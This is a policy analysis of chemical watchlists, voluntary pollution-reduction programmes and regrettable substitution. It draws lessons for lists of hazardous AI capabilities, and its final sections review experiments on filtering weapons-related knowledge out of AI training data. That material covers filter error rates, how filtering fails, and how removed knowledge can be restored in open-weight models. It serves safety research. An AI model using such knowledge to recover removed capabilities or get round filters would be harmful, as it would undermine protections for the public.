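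The pattern also shows a drawback of giving a list legal force. Companies respond more to such a list, but regulators may find it harder to add the chemicals that companies most want to keep. An AI list with legal consequences could have the same problem. A capability that developers' paying customers use every day, such as finding flaws in software, would be much harder to list than one that no developer sells.

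### Disclosure without a ban

Two American laws show what disclosure can do when no permit requirement is due to follow. The Toxics Release Inventory, the register that King and Lenox used to study Responsible Care, requires factories to publish their emissions but not to reduce them. When the first figures came out in 1989, shares in companies that had reported releases fell on average. The companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

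This suggests that investors can put pressure on a company if they learn something new about it. But companies whose figures shocked investors may also have had more waste to eliminate cheaply, and they probably attracted more attention from neighbours and regulators. Unlike a watchlist, which only identifies dangerous chemicals, the inventory links each chemical to a particular factory and an amount.

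California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, applies to products as well as factories. The state keeps a list of chemicals that cause cancer or harm reproduction, and a business must warn people before it knowingly exposes them to one, unless the exposure is very low. Private citizens and groups can sue a business that doesn't warn people. A company can keep selling the product with a warning label, or reformulate it and leave the label off.

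In recent interviews, many manufacturers and retailers said the law had led them to reformulate products, often for customers outside California too. Making one version for the whole country saves money, and retailers dislike stocking products with cancer warnings. These are again companies' own accounts, and because the companies also faced the threat of lawsuits, it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the label.

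Biomonitoring, which measures chemicals in people's blood and urine, provides a check on what companies say. Levels of several chemicals have fallen since California listed them, both in California and in the rest of the United States. Companies may have responded to the listings by changing their products nationwide, but federal rules, retailers' policies or consumer campaigns could also explain the decline. Comparing Californians with other Americans can't settle the question, because nationwide reformulation would lower exposure in both groups.

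## What did voluntary reduction programmes achieve?

American factories released 55 per cent less of 17 listed chemicals in 1995 than in 1988. The EPA credited much of the fall to its 33/50 Program, a voluntary scheme built around that list. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall would have happened anyway. A simple calculation suggests that companies that joined made extra cuts equal to about 11 per cent of 1990 releases. Later estimates for participating plants range from no detectable effect to a cut of two-thirds. There is a somewhat better case that naming the chemicals reduced releases than that joining the programme did.

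### How the programme worked

The EPA started the programme in February 1991. It chose 17 of the roughly 320 chemicals on the Toxics Release Inventory, including solvents such as toluene and metals such as lead and mercury. The 17 chemicals were highly toxic, companies released a lot of them, and the agency thought there were practical ways to reduce those releases. It aimed to cut national releases from their 1988 level by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995. "Releases" here includes waste sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal.

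To join, a company only had to write to the EPA and promise some reduction in any of the 17 chemicals. It set its own target and could drop out without penalty. Participants got a certificate and a mention in the agency's reports. Innes and Sam quote the EPA's assurance that participation was "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies would get neither leniency for joining nor extra scrutiny for refusing. In a May 1994 article for the magazine Resources, the economists Seema Arora and Timothy Cason examined whether the agency favoured participants. Eight of the 23 companies fined under the main American chemicals law in 1993 were participants, and those eight received the highest fines.

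The EPA invited between 7,500 and a little over 8,000 companies to join the 33/50 programme, depending on the count, and 1,294 did. *33/50 Program: The Final Record* (EPA, 1999) reports that 64 per cent of the companies with the largest releases took part, compared with less than 14 per cent of the smaller ones. Participants therefore accounted for more than 60 per cent of the 1988 releases. The agency had pursued the large companies much harder, so their higher response may reflect that attention as well as their size.

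The EPA could check the pledges of 779 participants against the 1988 figures. Of these participants, 593 met or exceeded their pledges and together cut their releases by 73 per cent. The other 186 fell short, and as a group released slightly more in 1995 than in 1990.

### What the totals show

The programme reached its 50 per cent goal in 1994, a year early. From 1988 to 1995, participants' releases fell by 64 per cent and other companies' by 40 per cent. An earlier EPA report gave 51 and 38 per cent. But measuring from 1988 gives the programme credit for two years of reductions made before it existed. The final report's data also allow a comparison by period:

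| Fall in releases | 1988–90, before the programme | 1990–95, during it | 1995–96, the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, listed chemicals | 20% | 55% | 10% |
| Non-participants, listed chemicals | 7% | 36% | 11% |
| All companies, listed chemicals | 15% | 47% | 11% |
| All companies, other chemicals on the register | 14% | 25% | Less than 0.1% |

In *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Harrison calculated how much of the fall in releases could be due to companies joining the programme. Releases fell by 47 per cent from 1990 to 1995, and participants' cuts amounted to 32 per cent of the 1990 total. Participants would still have made most of these cuts if they had only matched the non-participants' rate of reduction. The cuts beyond that rate came to 11 per cent of the 1990 total, and Harrison concluded that the programme's own effect was probably smaller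 still.

One reason is self-selection, since companies already planning large cuts could sign up for the credit. Monsanto, for example, had promised before the programme existed to reduce its toxic air emissions by 90 per cent, after the register's first figures showed it to be one of the largest polluters. In the table, participants' releases fell by about 11 per cent a year before the programme and about 15 per cent a year during it. Non-participants' releases fell by about 4 per cent a year before it and between 8 and 9 per cent a year during it. The declines sped up by a similar amount in both groups, so the gap between them in these totals is not evidence that joining helped. However, two years is a short period from which to judge a trend.

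Other laws covered some of the listed chemicals. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, the United States was due to end production of carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane by January 1996. Releases of these two chemicals fell by 86 per cent between 1990 and 1995, which accounts for 27 per cent of the total reduction in that period. Releases of the other 15 still fell by 40 per cent. Harrison also cites a 1997 study that found the strictness of state regulation to be one of the two most important factors in explaining why releases fell further in some states than in others.

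The GAO, which audits for Congress, had raised similar doubts while the programme was still running. Its report *Toxic Substances* found that companies outside the programme had made 26 per cent of the reductions reported by then, and that 40 per cent of the reductions had come before the programme began.

### Naming the chemicals or joining the programme?

Comparing participants with non-participants measures the effect of joining but not the effect of the list, because the EPA gave everyone the same list of 17 chemicals. If a company read the list and began replacing a solvent but never wrote to the agency, it would count as a non-participant, and its cuts would make the programme look less effective.

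The last two rows of the table are more useful for judging a watchlist. Before 1991, releases of listed and unlisted chemicals fell at almost the same rate. During the programme, releases of listed chemicals fell by 47 per cent (40 per cent without the two ozone-depleting chemicals), and releases of the others fell by 25 per cent. Releases of listed chemicals also kept falling in the year after the programme closed, while releases of the others hardly changed.

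Arora and Cason noticed the same change of pace in early data and suggested that it had spread beyond the participants, because substitutes developed for one company became available to all. Harrison was more sceptical, since non-participants had been cutting their releases before the programme and might have had other reasons to continue. The comparison is suggestive, but the EPA picked 17 chemicals that it thought companies could reduce, so they may have been easier to cut than the rest. New rules on hazardous air pollutants were also on the way.

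A later state programme provides some support. In September 2007, Ohio's environmental agency invited 100 of the state's largest emitters to join its Tox-Minus Initiative and set their own five-year targets. Forty-four accepted, and nine other plants joined uninvited. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) compared emissions between similar plants and found that invited plants significantly reduced their air emissions whether or not they joined. Participants did better than non-participants only on emissions that the Clean Air Act already covered. Ohio had singled out particular plants and asked them for cuts, which none of the AI lists does. Some of the decline may also have been chance, since emissions at plants picked for an unusually high year tend to fall afterwards.

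Bui and Kapon, cited by Griffiths and colleagues, found that state pollution-prevention programmes reduced the average plant's annual releases by 10 to 15 per cent compared with plants in states without them. Comparing whole states avoids the bias that arises when companies choose whether to join.

### Why the careful studies disagree

Khanna and Damon (1999) studied the chemical industry from 1991 to 1993 and found that participants cut their releases by more than non-participants, after allowing for the kinds of company that joined. Later findings conflicted. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, concluded that participation made no difference. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA’s Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that it did make a difference, and Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life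 after Death?*, reported reductions of up to 66 per cent. Carrión-Flores, Innes and Sam (2013) studied invention rather than emissions. The studies used different definitions of a participant and made different comparisons.

| Study | Participants | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon | Chemical companies that joined | Chemical companies that did not | Larger cuts by participants |
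| Vidovic and Khanna | 126 plants that made their own commitment | 1,908 other plants of companies that had joined | No reliable difference |
| Bi and Khanna | Plants that made their own commitment | All other eligible plants | Significantly faster cuts by participants |
| Hoang and colleagues | Participating manufacturing plants | Other plants, about 20,000 in all | Cuts of 25% or 66%, depending on the method |
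| Carrión-Flores and colleagues | Industries where many companies joined | Industries where fewer joined | Fewer environmental patents afterwards |

Vidovic and Khanna used the narrowest comparison. Their 2,034 plants all belonged to 197 companies that had joined, but only 126 of the plants had made a commitment of their own. A company got its certificate even if just one plant took part, so an individual plant gained little publicity by committing. They wanted to know whether a promise reduces emissions without that reward. Releases fell by 46 per cent at the committed plants and 43 per cent at the others. But an uncommitted plant might still have cut its releases because its parent company had joined, in which case the programme worked but its effect would not show up in this comparison.

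Their result is also less clear than their conclusion, and is weak evidence in either direction. Committed plants had significantly lower releases in one of the three main models, which takes account of government inspections. In the other two, the difference was not statistically significant, though it wasn't close to zero. Taken at face value, the first of those two implies that releases were about 43 per cent lower at committed plants, with a margin of error from about 75 per cent lower to about 30 per cent higher.

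Vidovic and Khanna then widened the sample to 8,583 plants, including those of companies that had refused to join. Committed plants had cut their releases by 51 per cent and the others by 39 per cent, but this gap was no longer significant once they controlled for other differences between the plants. Bi and Khanna made a similar comparison but got a different result. When Vidovic and Khanna applied an earlier version of Bi and Khanna's method to their own data, participants even seemed to have increased their releases slightly. The choice of control group therefore explains only some of the disagreement, and the rest must come from details of the data and the models.

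Bi and Khanna explain why some studies might underestimate the programmes' effect. Their own estimate shrank when they counted every plant of a participating company as a participant, which dilutes any effect by including plants that made no commitment.

The estimate of 66 per cent is the least reliable of these figures. Hoang and colleagues weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and first compared how participants and non-participants had changed since 1988–90, which gave a reduction of 25 per cent during the programme. They also used an instrumental variable, because companies chose whether to join. This is something that makes joining more likely but has no other connection with emissions. They chose whether the plant's parent company was among the roughly 600 that the EPA invited in the first round, and the estimate rose to 66 per cent.

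They justified this choice by saying that the EPA had picked those companies from *Fortune* magazine's rankings and not for their emissions. According to the agency's final report, however, it invited the companies with the largest releases first. The same three researchers later agreed in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017). The largest polluters faced more pressure to improve from many sources, and an invitation may itself have prompted cuts, as it seems to have done in Ohio. The method would wrongly attribute the effects of both to joining.

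### Did the effect last?

In the simpler comparison by Hoang and colleagues, participants' releases were 33 per cent lower in 1996–2004 and 28 per cent lower in 2005–2013, relative to non-participants and to the years before the programme. Both figures include the original 25 per cent cut. The three figures are statistically indistinguishable, so the gap between participants and non-participants opened during the programme and then stayed much the same. However, McGuire and colleagues report that Bi and Khanna found no effect on emissions in the years just after the programme.

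Participants also cut their releases of chemicals that were never on the list, by 10 per cent during the programme, 26 per cent in the next period and 58 per cent in the last. Hoang and colleagues interpret this as a benefit that spread from the listed chemicals. It could equally indicate a flaw in the method, because a programme that closed in 1995 is an unlikely cause of a gap that was still widening more than ten years later. Perhaps the companies that joined were becoming cleaner anyway, in which case some of the estimated effect on the listed chemicals is not due to the programme either.

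Carrión-Flores and colleagues found that environmental patenting rose in industries with high participation while the programme ran and fell after it ended. Companies may have brought forward inventions they would have made later, or run out of easy ideas. Hoang and colleagues object that many useful changes in factories are never patented and that factories never use many of the inventions that are, so they instead counted the steps that plants reported taking to produce less waste. Participants took more of these steps than non-participants during the programme, but the gap also shrank over time.

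### Replacement or treatment?

A company could cut its releases of a chemical without giving it up. The EPA hoped that participants would prevent pollution at its source, but it counted all reductions equally. It also excluded waste sent away for recycling or burned for energy from the totals, so a plant could improve its figures by changing where its waste went. Only 90 companies made pledges solely to use less of the chemicals.

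McGuire and colleagues studied about 12,000 plants. During the programme, participants were more likely than other plants both to prevent waste and to recycle, burn or treat it. Afterwards, they were still more likely to recycle, burn or treat waste, but no longer more likely to prevent it. They also shifted towards treatment, which the EPA ranked below preventing, recycling or recovering waste.

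Whether a company replaced a chemical depended partly on whether it had a substitute. Eaton, a manufacturer, planned to replace a chlorinated solvent used to clean metal parts with less toxic materials, and to stop using solvent-based paints. Eastman Kodak could not find a substitute for the solvent dichloromethane, so it changed its equipment and processes to let less of it escape. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to keep a capability and restrict access to it. Joining may also have changed how companies were run. Sam, Innes and Khanna found that participation encouraged companies to adopt a formal system for managing environmental performance, and that this system lowered releases of the listed chemicals.

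### Data that companies had to report

All the emissions studies relied on figures that factories had to report by law, whether or not they joined a programme. Without these figures, the studies would have had no data on non-participants and no record from before 1991. The figures are imperfect, because factories may estimate their releases and few officials check them, but a company could not simply stop reporting after a bad year.

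Most voluntary schemes have nothing similar. Harrison cites a European Commission review of 137 voluntary agreements in 1997, of which 118 did not require companies to report their results and 47 required no monitoring. ARET, Canada's counterpart to 33/50, claimed a 67 per cent reduction by the end of 1998. Each plant could choose its own starting year, as far back as 1988, so it could pick a year when its emissions were high. About half of the claimed reduction came before ARET launched in 1994, and the official register covered only about half of ARET's chemicals.

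Self-reported results can also show a reduction where there was an increase. The US Department of Energy ran a voluntary register where companies reported their cuts in greenhouse gases. Kim and Lyon found that participants' emissions had risen, while those of non-participants had fallen. An AI watchlist would face the same problem if the only evidence that a developer had dropped a capability was its own announcement.

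### A current case: food dyes

In April 2025, the US government asked food companies to stop using six petroleum-based dyes by the end of 2026. It relied on persuasion and neither banned the six dyes nor signed an agreement with the companies. That June, Kraft Heinz and General Mills promised to remove such dyes from their American products by the end of 2027, a year later than the government wanted. Kraft Heinz said that about 90 per cent of its American sales already came from products without them, and General Mills said that 85 per cent of its retail range was already free of them. As with 33/50, much of what companies can cite as results came before the request.

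The effect of the federal request is hard to separate from that of state law. In 2024 California banned six dyes from school food, starting at the end of 2027. West Virginia passed a wider ban in March 2025, a month before the federal request, to take effect in 2028. Even without the request, a company that sells one recipe nationwide would have had reason to change it by about the date that Kraft Heinz and General Mills chose. Since those pledges are not yet due, the products reformulated so far may be the easiest to change. Outsiders will be able to check the result, though, because American labels must name each of these dyes.

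## Were the replacement chemicals safer?

Companies have sometimes replaced a hazardous chemical with a close relative that proved as hazardous or more so, which is called regrettable substitution. Use of the original then falls to zero, but people may be no safer. The volume figures from Denmark and Sweden can't be used to detect this, because they only cover the listed chemicals.

### The PFOA Stewardship Program

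PFOA is one of the PFAS, compounds often called "forever chemicals". In January 2006, the EPA asked eight large manufacturers to phase it out voluntarily. PFOA lasts for years in the environment and in the body, most Americans had some in their blood, and it had harmed laboratory animals.

The EPA's *Fact Sheet* on the programme lists two goals. By 2010, each company would cut its factory emissions of PFOA, and the amount left in its products, by 95 per cent from 2000 levels. It would also work towards eliminating both by 2015. The goals applied to operations worldwide. They also covered "higher homologues", which are similar molecules with longer carbon chains, as well as chemicals that break down into PFOA.

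All eight companies (Arkema, Asahi, Ciba, Clariant, Daikin, DuPont, 3M/Dyneon and Solvay Solexis) had joined by 1 March. The EPA (2006) quoted an official who praised "100 percent participation and 100 percent commitment". About one in six of the companies invited to the 33/50 Program joined, and those that did set their own targets.

The companies reported their progress every year. The EPA's *2010/2015 PFOA Stewardship Program*, a summary of the 2014 reports, lists most of the cuts as between 99 and 100 per cent. But Arkema had cut its American emissions by 91 per cent, still short of the 2010 goal, and was releasing between 500 and 2,000 kilograms. Clariant said only that it had cut its PFOA emissions outside the United States by more than 80 per cent, but it had just one kilogram left to eliminate.

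The EPA reports that all eight companies say they met the goals. The figures are the companies' own, some details are confidential, and some companies used a baseline other than 2000. As with 33/50, the programme also gets credit for any cuts made between the early baseline and its launch. But emissions close to zero are a much stronger result than 33/50 achieved, even if other pressures contributed. Companies outside the programme may still make or import PFOA. The EPA also issued rules requiring 90 days' notice before anyone starts a new use of many related chemicals, so that it has time to review the use.

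Some of the eight companies left the PFAS business, but most switched to other chemicals. *EPA says industry is voluntarily reducing toxic chemicals*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, reported that more than 150 replacements had been developed while the programme was still running.

### Was GenX safer than PFOA?

The best-known replacement is GenX, the common name for HFPO dimer acid and its ammonium salt. DuPont adopted it in 2009 to replace PFOA in making fluoropolymers, the family of plastics that includes non-stick coatings. According to the EPA's *Human Health Toxicity Values for Hexafluoropropylene Oxide (HFPO) Dimer Acid* (2021), the agency had reviewed GenX before the switch, but the toxicity tests it had then lasted no more than 28 days, which is too short to reveal most cancers. A two-year study followed only in 2013. GenX also contaminated the Cape Fear River in North Carolina,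 a source of drinking water.

The EPA's reference dose for a chemical is the amount a person could take in every day for life without expected harm, so of the two chemicals, the one with the lower dose is more toxic.

| Chemical and year of assessment | Reference dose (nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PFOA, 2016 | 20 | Animal studies |
| GenX, 2018 draft | 80 | Animal studies |
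| GenX, 2021 | 3 | Animal studies |
| PFOA, 2024 | 0.03 | Human studies |

In 2018, GenX looked four times safer than PFOA. By October 2021 it looked about seven times more toxic, and Bloomberg Law's *EPA Declares GenX Most Toxic of ‘Forever Chemicals’ Quartet* (2021) reported that it was the most hazardous of the four PFAS the EPA had assessed. The EPA had divided the daily dose of GenX it considered safe by ten because important studies were missing. Without that step, GenX would still have looked slightly safer than PFOA.

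The ranking reversed again when the EPA (2024) based its new safe-dose figure for PFOA on studies of people, which linked the chemical to weaker responses to childhood vaccines, lower birth weight and higher cholesterol. On current figures, PFOA is 100 times more toxic than GenX, so GenX does not meet the strict definition of a regrettable substitute. But the comparison is uneven, because the EPA had no equivalent human studies of GenX, and PFOA's figure fell sharply once the agency used human data.

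GenX is less toxic than PFOA, but that does not make it safe. It is now on Europe's Candidate List too. In the United States, the EPA (2024) limited it to 10 parts per trillion in drinking water, compared with 4 for PFOA.

The US drinking-water limit on GenX, one of the chemicals the eight companies adopted, is for now less certain than the limit on PFOA, which they gave up. On 18 May 2026, the EPA proposed to withdraw the limits on GenX and some other PFAS, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. It also proposed to keep the limits on PFOA and a related chemical, PFOS, but give water suppliers up to two more years to meet them. HealthDay's *Rollback of PFAS Drinking Water Standards Raises Safety Fears* (2026) quotes the head of the EPA describing the science on PFOA and PFOS as "some of the strongest on any drinking water contaminant we regulate".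 He said that the other limits had procedural flaws and that their replacements might be even stricter. Jones (2026), in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, reported that neither proposal was final by 21 November.

### "BPA-free" products

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used in hard plastics, food can linings, and thermal receipt paper. It can act like a hormone in the body. After several countries banned it from baby bottles, manufacturers began labeling many products "BPA-free". *Regrettable Substitutes and the Brain* (2024) calls this label deceptive because buyers can't tell from it when a manufacturer has substituted another bisphenol. The most common replacements are bisphenol S (BPS) and bisphenol F (BPF).

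Rochester and Bolden (2015), in *Bisphenol S and F*, reviewed 32 studies of BPS and BPF. Most found that the two chemicals' hormonal effects were similar to BPA's and of the same order of magnitude. *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* reports that, on a scale where BPA's strength in mimicking oestrogen is 1, BPF averages 1.07 and BPS 0.32. People are also widely exposed to the replacements. The same paper cites an American study that found BPA in 96 per cent of urine samples, BPS in 89 per cent and BPF in 67 per cent.

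BPS is therefore weaker than BPA by this measure, but it has the same kind of effect. This doesn't prove that it causes as much disease, since 25 of the 32 studies that Rochester and Bolden reviewed used only cells or other laboratory preparations, not living animals. In a later review, *Bisphenol S in Food Causes Hormonal and Obesogenic Effects* (2020), BPS seemed to do more damage than BPA to the reproductive system but was less likely to damage DNA or weaken the immune system. The evidence is too thin to rank the two overall, but there is no good reason to treat "BPA-free" as a sign of safety when the replacement is BPS.

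### Why companies choose a close relative

A company that has to give up a chemical usually wants to change as little else as possible. A similar molecule is likely to work in the same machines, at similar temperatures and with the same ingredients. The company may not have to redesign the product, and customers may not notice the difference. But the features that make two molecules interchangeable in a factory can also make them act alike in the body.

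A list of individual chemicals doesn't discourage replacing a listed chemical with a similar unlisted one. If a list names only BPA, a purchasing manager who checks it for BPS will find no match, and the product will pass.

Missing data make the replacement look better still. Suppose researchers have tested an old chemical for ten kinds of harm and found three, but have tested its relative for only two and found none. The relative looks safer, though nobody has tested it for the other eight. According to *Neuroendocrine Disruption of Reproduction by Bisphenols and Phthalates* (2026), scientists still know considerably less about the biological effects of BPA's substitutes than about those of BPA. Companies also have little reason to pay for long studies that might put their new product on the next list.

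### Listing whole groups

One remedy is to list related chemicals together so that a company gains nothing by switching between them, though it can still choose a replacement just outside the group. The PFOA programme did some of this grouping. Its goals covered longer-chain relatives, so a company couldn't meet them by switching to one of those. But GenX fell outside the group because its chain is shorter and built differently.

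Regulators can also limit a group's combined effect, as the 2024 American drinking-water rule does for mixtures of GenX and three other PFAS. Each chemical's concentration is divided by a level that the EPA considers safe, and the sum of the results may not exceed 1. Water with 8 parts per trillion each of GenX and PFNA, another of the four, would meet the separate limit of 10 for each chemical but fail the mixture limit, because the total would be 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The EPA now proposes to withdraw the mixture limit as well.

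Manufacturers object that broad groups include useful substances that nobody has shown to be harmful. Fluoropolymer producers, for example, argue that their finished plastics are very stable, with molecules too large to enter living cells, and that medical devices and electronics depend on them. The objection has some merit. Even the bisphenols differ in which organs they harm most, although the 2020 review still recommended the same legal restrictions for BPS as for BPA. But manufacturing a harmless product can still cause harm. Companies used both PFOA and GenX to make fluoropolymers, and the pollution came from the factories.

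Broad restrictions also take regulators longer to prepare. The European Commission's *Workshop for substitution of targeted hazardous chemicals supporting background document* (2024) describes how hard it is to prepare a restriction on PFAS as a group, because they have so many uses and users. An ordinary restriction takes three to five years. Regulators can exempt valuable uses, but someone has to examine each request. In the meantime, companies can keep using every chemical in the group, including the most harmful.

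Whether a group listing is fair depends largely on who must produce the missing evidence. If authorities must prove that each chemical is harmful, untested relatives stay on the market for years. Requiring companies to prove that a relative is safe before it can leave the group may lead them to give up some harmless chemicals, because the tests cost more than the product earns. That loss is less serious when the list has no legal force, since companies can keep using a chemical they believe is safe.

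### Assessing the alternatives first

A company can also assess the alternatives before it switches. The company sets out what the chemical does in the product, identifies other ways to achieve this, and compares their hazards, performance and cost. A careful assessor treats a missing test as a reason for doubt, as the EPA did when it divided the reference dose for GenX by ten.

European law requires such an analysis from any company that applies for a permit to keep using a chemical on the Authorisation List. However, the Commission says that applicants wait about three years on average for ECHA's opinion, and that substitution is still slow. The requirement also doesn't cover companies that switch to a related chemical, because they don't need a permit.

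Massachusetts requires companies that use large quantities of certain toxic chemicals to look for ways to use less, and it funds two bodies to help them. According to the Commission, companies in the state cut their use of toxic chemicals by 75 per cent between 2000 and 2020, and their releases by 91 per cent. These figures have no control group. The Commission's most striking example is trichloroethylene, whose use fell by 95 per cent from 1990 to 2020. But its use fell just as steeply in Denmark and Sweden, so the Massachusetts law may not explain the whole decline. The totals also don't show whether the replacements were safer.

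Assessments are limited by the available data. GenX went through a government review but still caused concern later, because long-term studies did not yet exist. OECD's *Cross Country Analysis* (2023), based on a survey of governments and a workshop, reports that important data gaps remain and that companies hesitate to switch out of "fear of the unknown". It also calls for a clearer definition of regrettable substitution. Without one, people who accept the same figures can still disagree about whether GenX qualifies.

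### Asking whether the function is needed

Sometimes a company can avoid the whole family of chemicals by asking what the product needs to do. A shop that switches its receipt paper from BPA to BPS is still using a bisphenol, but it could avoid both by emailing receipts. A manufacturer of food containers can use a different plastic. *Tetramethyl Bisphenol F* (2025) lists polypropylene and polyethylene among the materials that companies have adopted in place of bisphenols. These materials need safety tests too, but they are less likely to share the original hazard because they have a different chemical structure.

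European rules on persistent pollutants apply a version of this test. They exempt only essential uses that have no safer alternative, and only after someone has reported on the search for one. The test works best when the chemical provides a convenience, such as a stain-resistant finish on a sofa. It helps much less when a patient depends on the product, and people will disagree about which uses are essential.

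### Naming the item or the property

These remedies all focus on why a chemical is a concern rather than on the chemical itself. But most lists still name chemicals. Even ChemSec, which selects substances for the SIN List by their hazardous properties, records them by registry number. When a list names a chemical, a company can check for the name in seconds and a laboratory can test for the chemical, but a company can also satisfy the list by switching to a chemical with a different name. An entry that covered anything that persists in the body or mimics a hormone would include close relatives with the same property, but someone would have to pay for the tests to identify them. Anyone drawing up a list of chemicals or AI capabilities therefore has to decide whether to name the item or the property that makes it hazardous.

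## Can a hazardous AI capability be left out or replaced?

A developer can leave some kinds of dangerous knowledge out of a model by deleting documents about it before training. In experiments since 2025, researchers have trained models that know less about biological weapons, or about viruses, and do about as well as other models on most other subjects. It is unclear whether this works for hacking, because hacking uses the same skills as ordinary programming. A behaviour such as deception is even harder to leave out, because a developer cannot remove it by deleting a particular set of documents. Safer replacements for hazardous capabilities are mostly still proposals.

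### Filtering the training data

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pre-training, so the most direct way to keep a subject out is to remove it from the training text beforehand. The developer lists hazardous subjects and collects example documents that do and don't cover them. It uses these to train a classifier, a smaller model that scores how likely each document is to be hazardous. The developer then drops every document that scores above a chosen threshold and trains the main model from scratch on the rest. Finally, it tests the model on both the hazardous subjects and general knowledge. Ideally, it compares the results with those of an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered text, a control that the Danish list of undesirable chemicals never had.

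Hazardous documents are rare, so even an accurate filter removes mostly harmless ones. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a collection of 1,000,000 are hazardous, and a filter catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would remove 950 hazardous documents and 9,990 harmless ones.

| | Hazardous documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 1,000 | 999,000 |
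| Removed | 950 | 9,990 |
| Left in | 50 | 989,010 |

The developer loses more than ten harmless documents for every hazardous one it removes, and 50 hazardous ones get through. It could recheck the 10,940 flagged documents with a slower, better classifier. If this restored 90 per cent of the harmless documents and 2 per cent of the hazardous ones, the developer would lose only 999 harmless documents, but 69 hazardous ones would get through.

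O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter like this for knowledge related to biological weapons, described in *Deep Ignorance*. The first stage searched for key terms, and more than 90 per cent of documents passed without further review. A classifier then checked the rest. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training. For their most strictly filtered model, they skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the key terms, which was about 8 per cent of the data in the main phase of training and 9 per cent in the final phase. Using the classifier in the final phase reduced the share removed there to 5 per cent.

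Hazardous documents that a filter misses may still matter, because a model can learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that picked up basic French from short French passages in English documents. They therefore compared filtering whole documents with filtering individual words and word fragments. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology. For the same loss of medical ability, models trained with the finer filter kept more of their ability in biology.

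### What the filtered models lost and kept

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026).

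| Experiment | Subject left out | Effect on that subject | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Knowledge related to biological weapons | No better than guessing on the harder of two tests | No loss found outside biology |
| Chen and colleagues | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Score fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing gives 25 | No significant loss |
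| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | About as good as guessing on two medical exams | No noticeable loss |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | Worse predictions about viral mutations in the two largest models | Almost none |

Anthropic's result is the most modest. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above guessing and the filtered one 5.8 points above, so filtering removed a third of what the model knew by this measure. But the unfiltered model didn't know much to begin with. The experiment also showed how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. Chen and colleagues tried several classifiers and added the one that did best on test documents as a second stage. The resulting model scored slightly higher on weapons questions than the unfiltered one. They suggest the reason is that real training documents differ from the test documents, which an AI model had written.

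O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. both tested their models with WMDP, a multiple-choice test that serves as a harmless proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Its biology questions are partly guessable. O'Brien et al. found that always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. WMDP also tests mainly factual knowledge, so a low score is better evidence that the filter removed some knowledge than that the model would be useless to an attacker.

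Filtering seems to have a greater effect in larger models. Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters (weights). A model trained on unfiltered text could have matched its medical ability with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the effect was smaller, and an unfiltered model would have needed about one-thirtieth of the computation. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. But these figures compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one. Roland and colleagues caution that, in absolute terms, larger models are still better than smaller ones at the subjects they are not supposed to know. A capability threshold concerns the absolute level, so a developer could filter successfully by the researchers' measure and still cross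 the threshold with its next, larger model.

O'Brien is pessimistic for a similar reason, writing on the forum LessWrong that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't hold up as models improve. O'Brien also worried that companies were treating it as a robust solution. The experiments can't confirm or refute the prediction about filtering because they used small models. O'Brien and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion parameters, whereas Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion.

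Filtering training data doesn't always work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found it ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The paper concludes that success may depend on details of the method, but comparing methods is difficult because developers often don't publish how much data they removed. A developer may also not discover that its filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and would then have to start again.

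People can sometimes restore knowledge that a developer has removed, which matters most for open-weight models. Researchers disagree about how durable filtering the training data is. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks it among the most durable defences available, while Maiwald and colleagues judged it not durable in their protein models. These assessments use different standards. The framework compares filtering with the weaker changes that developers make after training, whereas Maiwald and colleagues asked whether filtering would stop someone with modest resources.

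### Viruses and biology models

Developers of biology models have already left out hazardous data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins. The effect on Evo 2 is less clear, because nobody knows how well it would have performed with the missing genomes.

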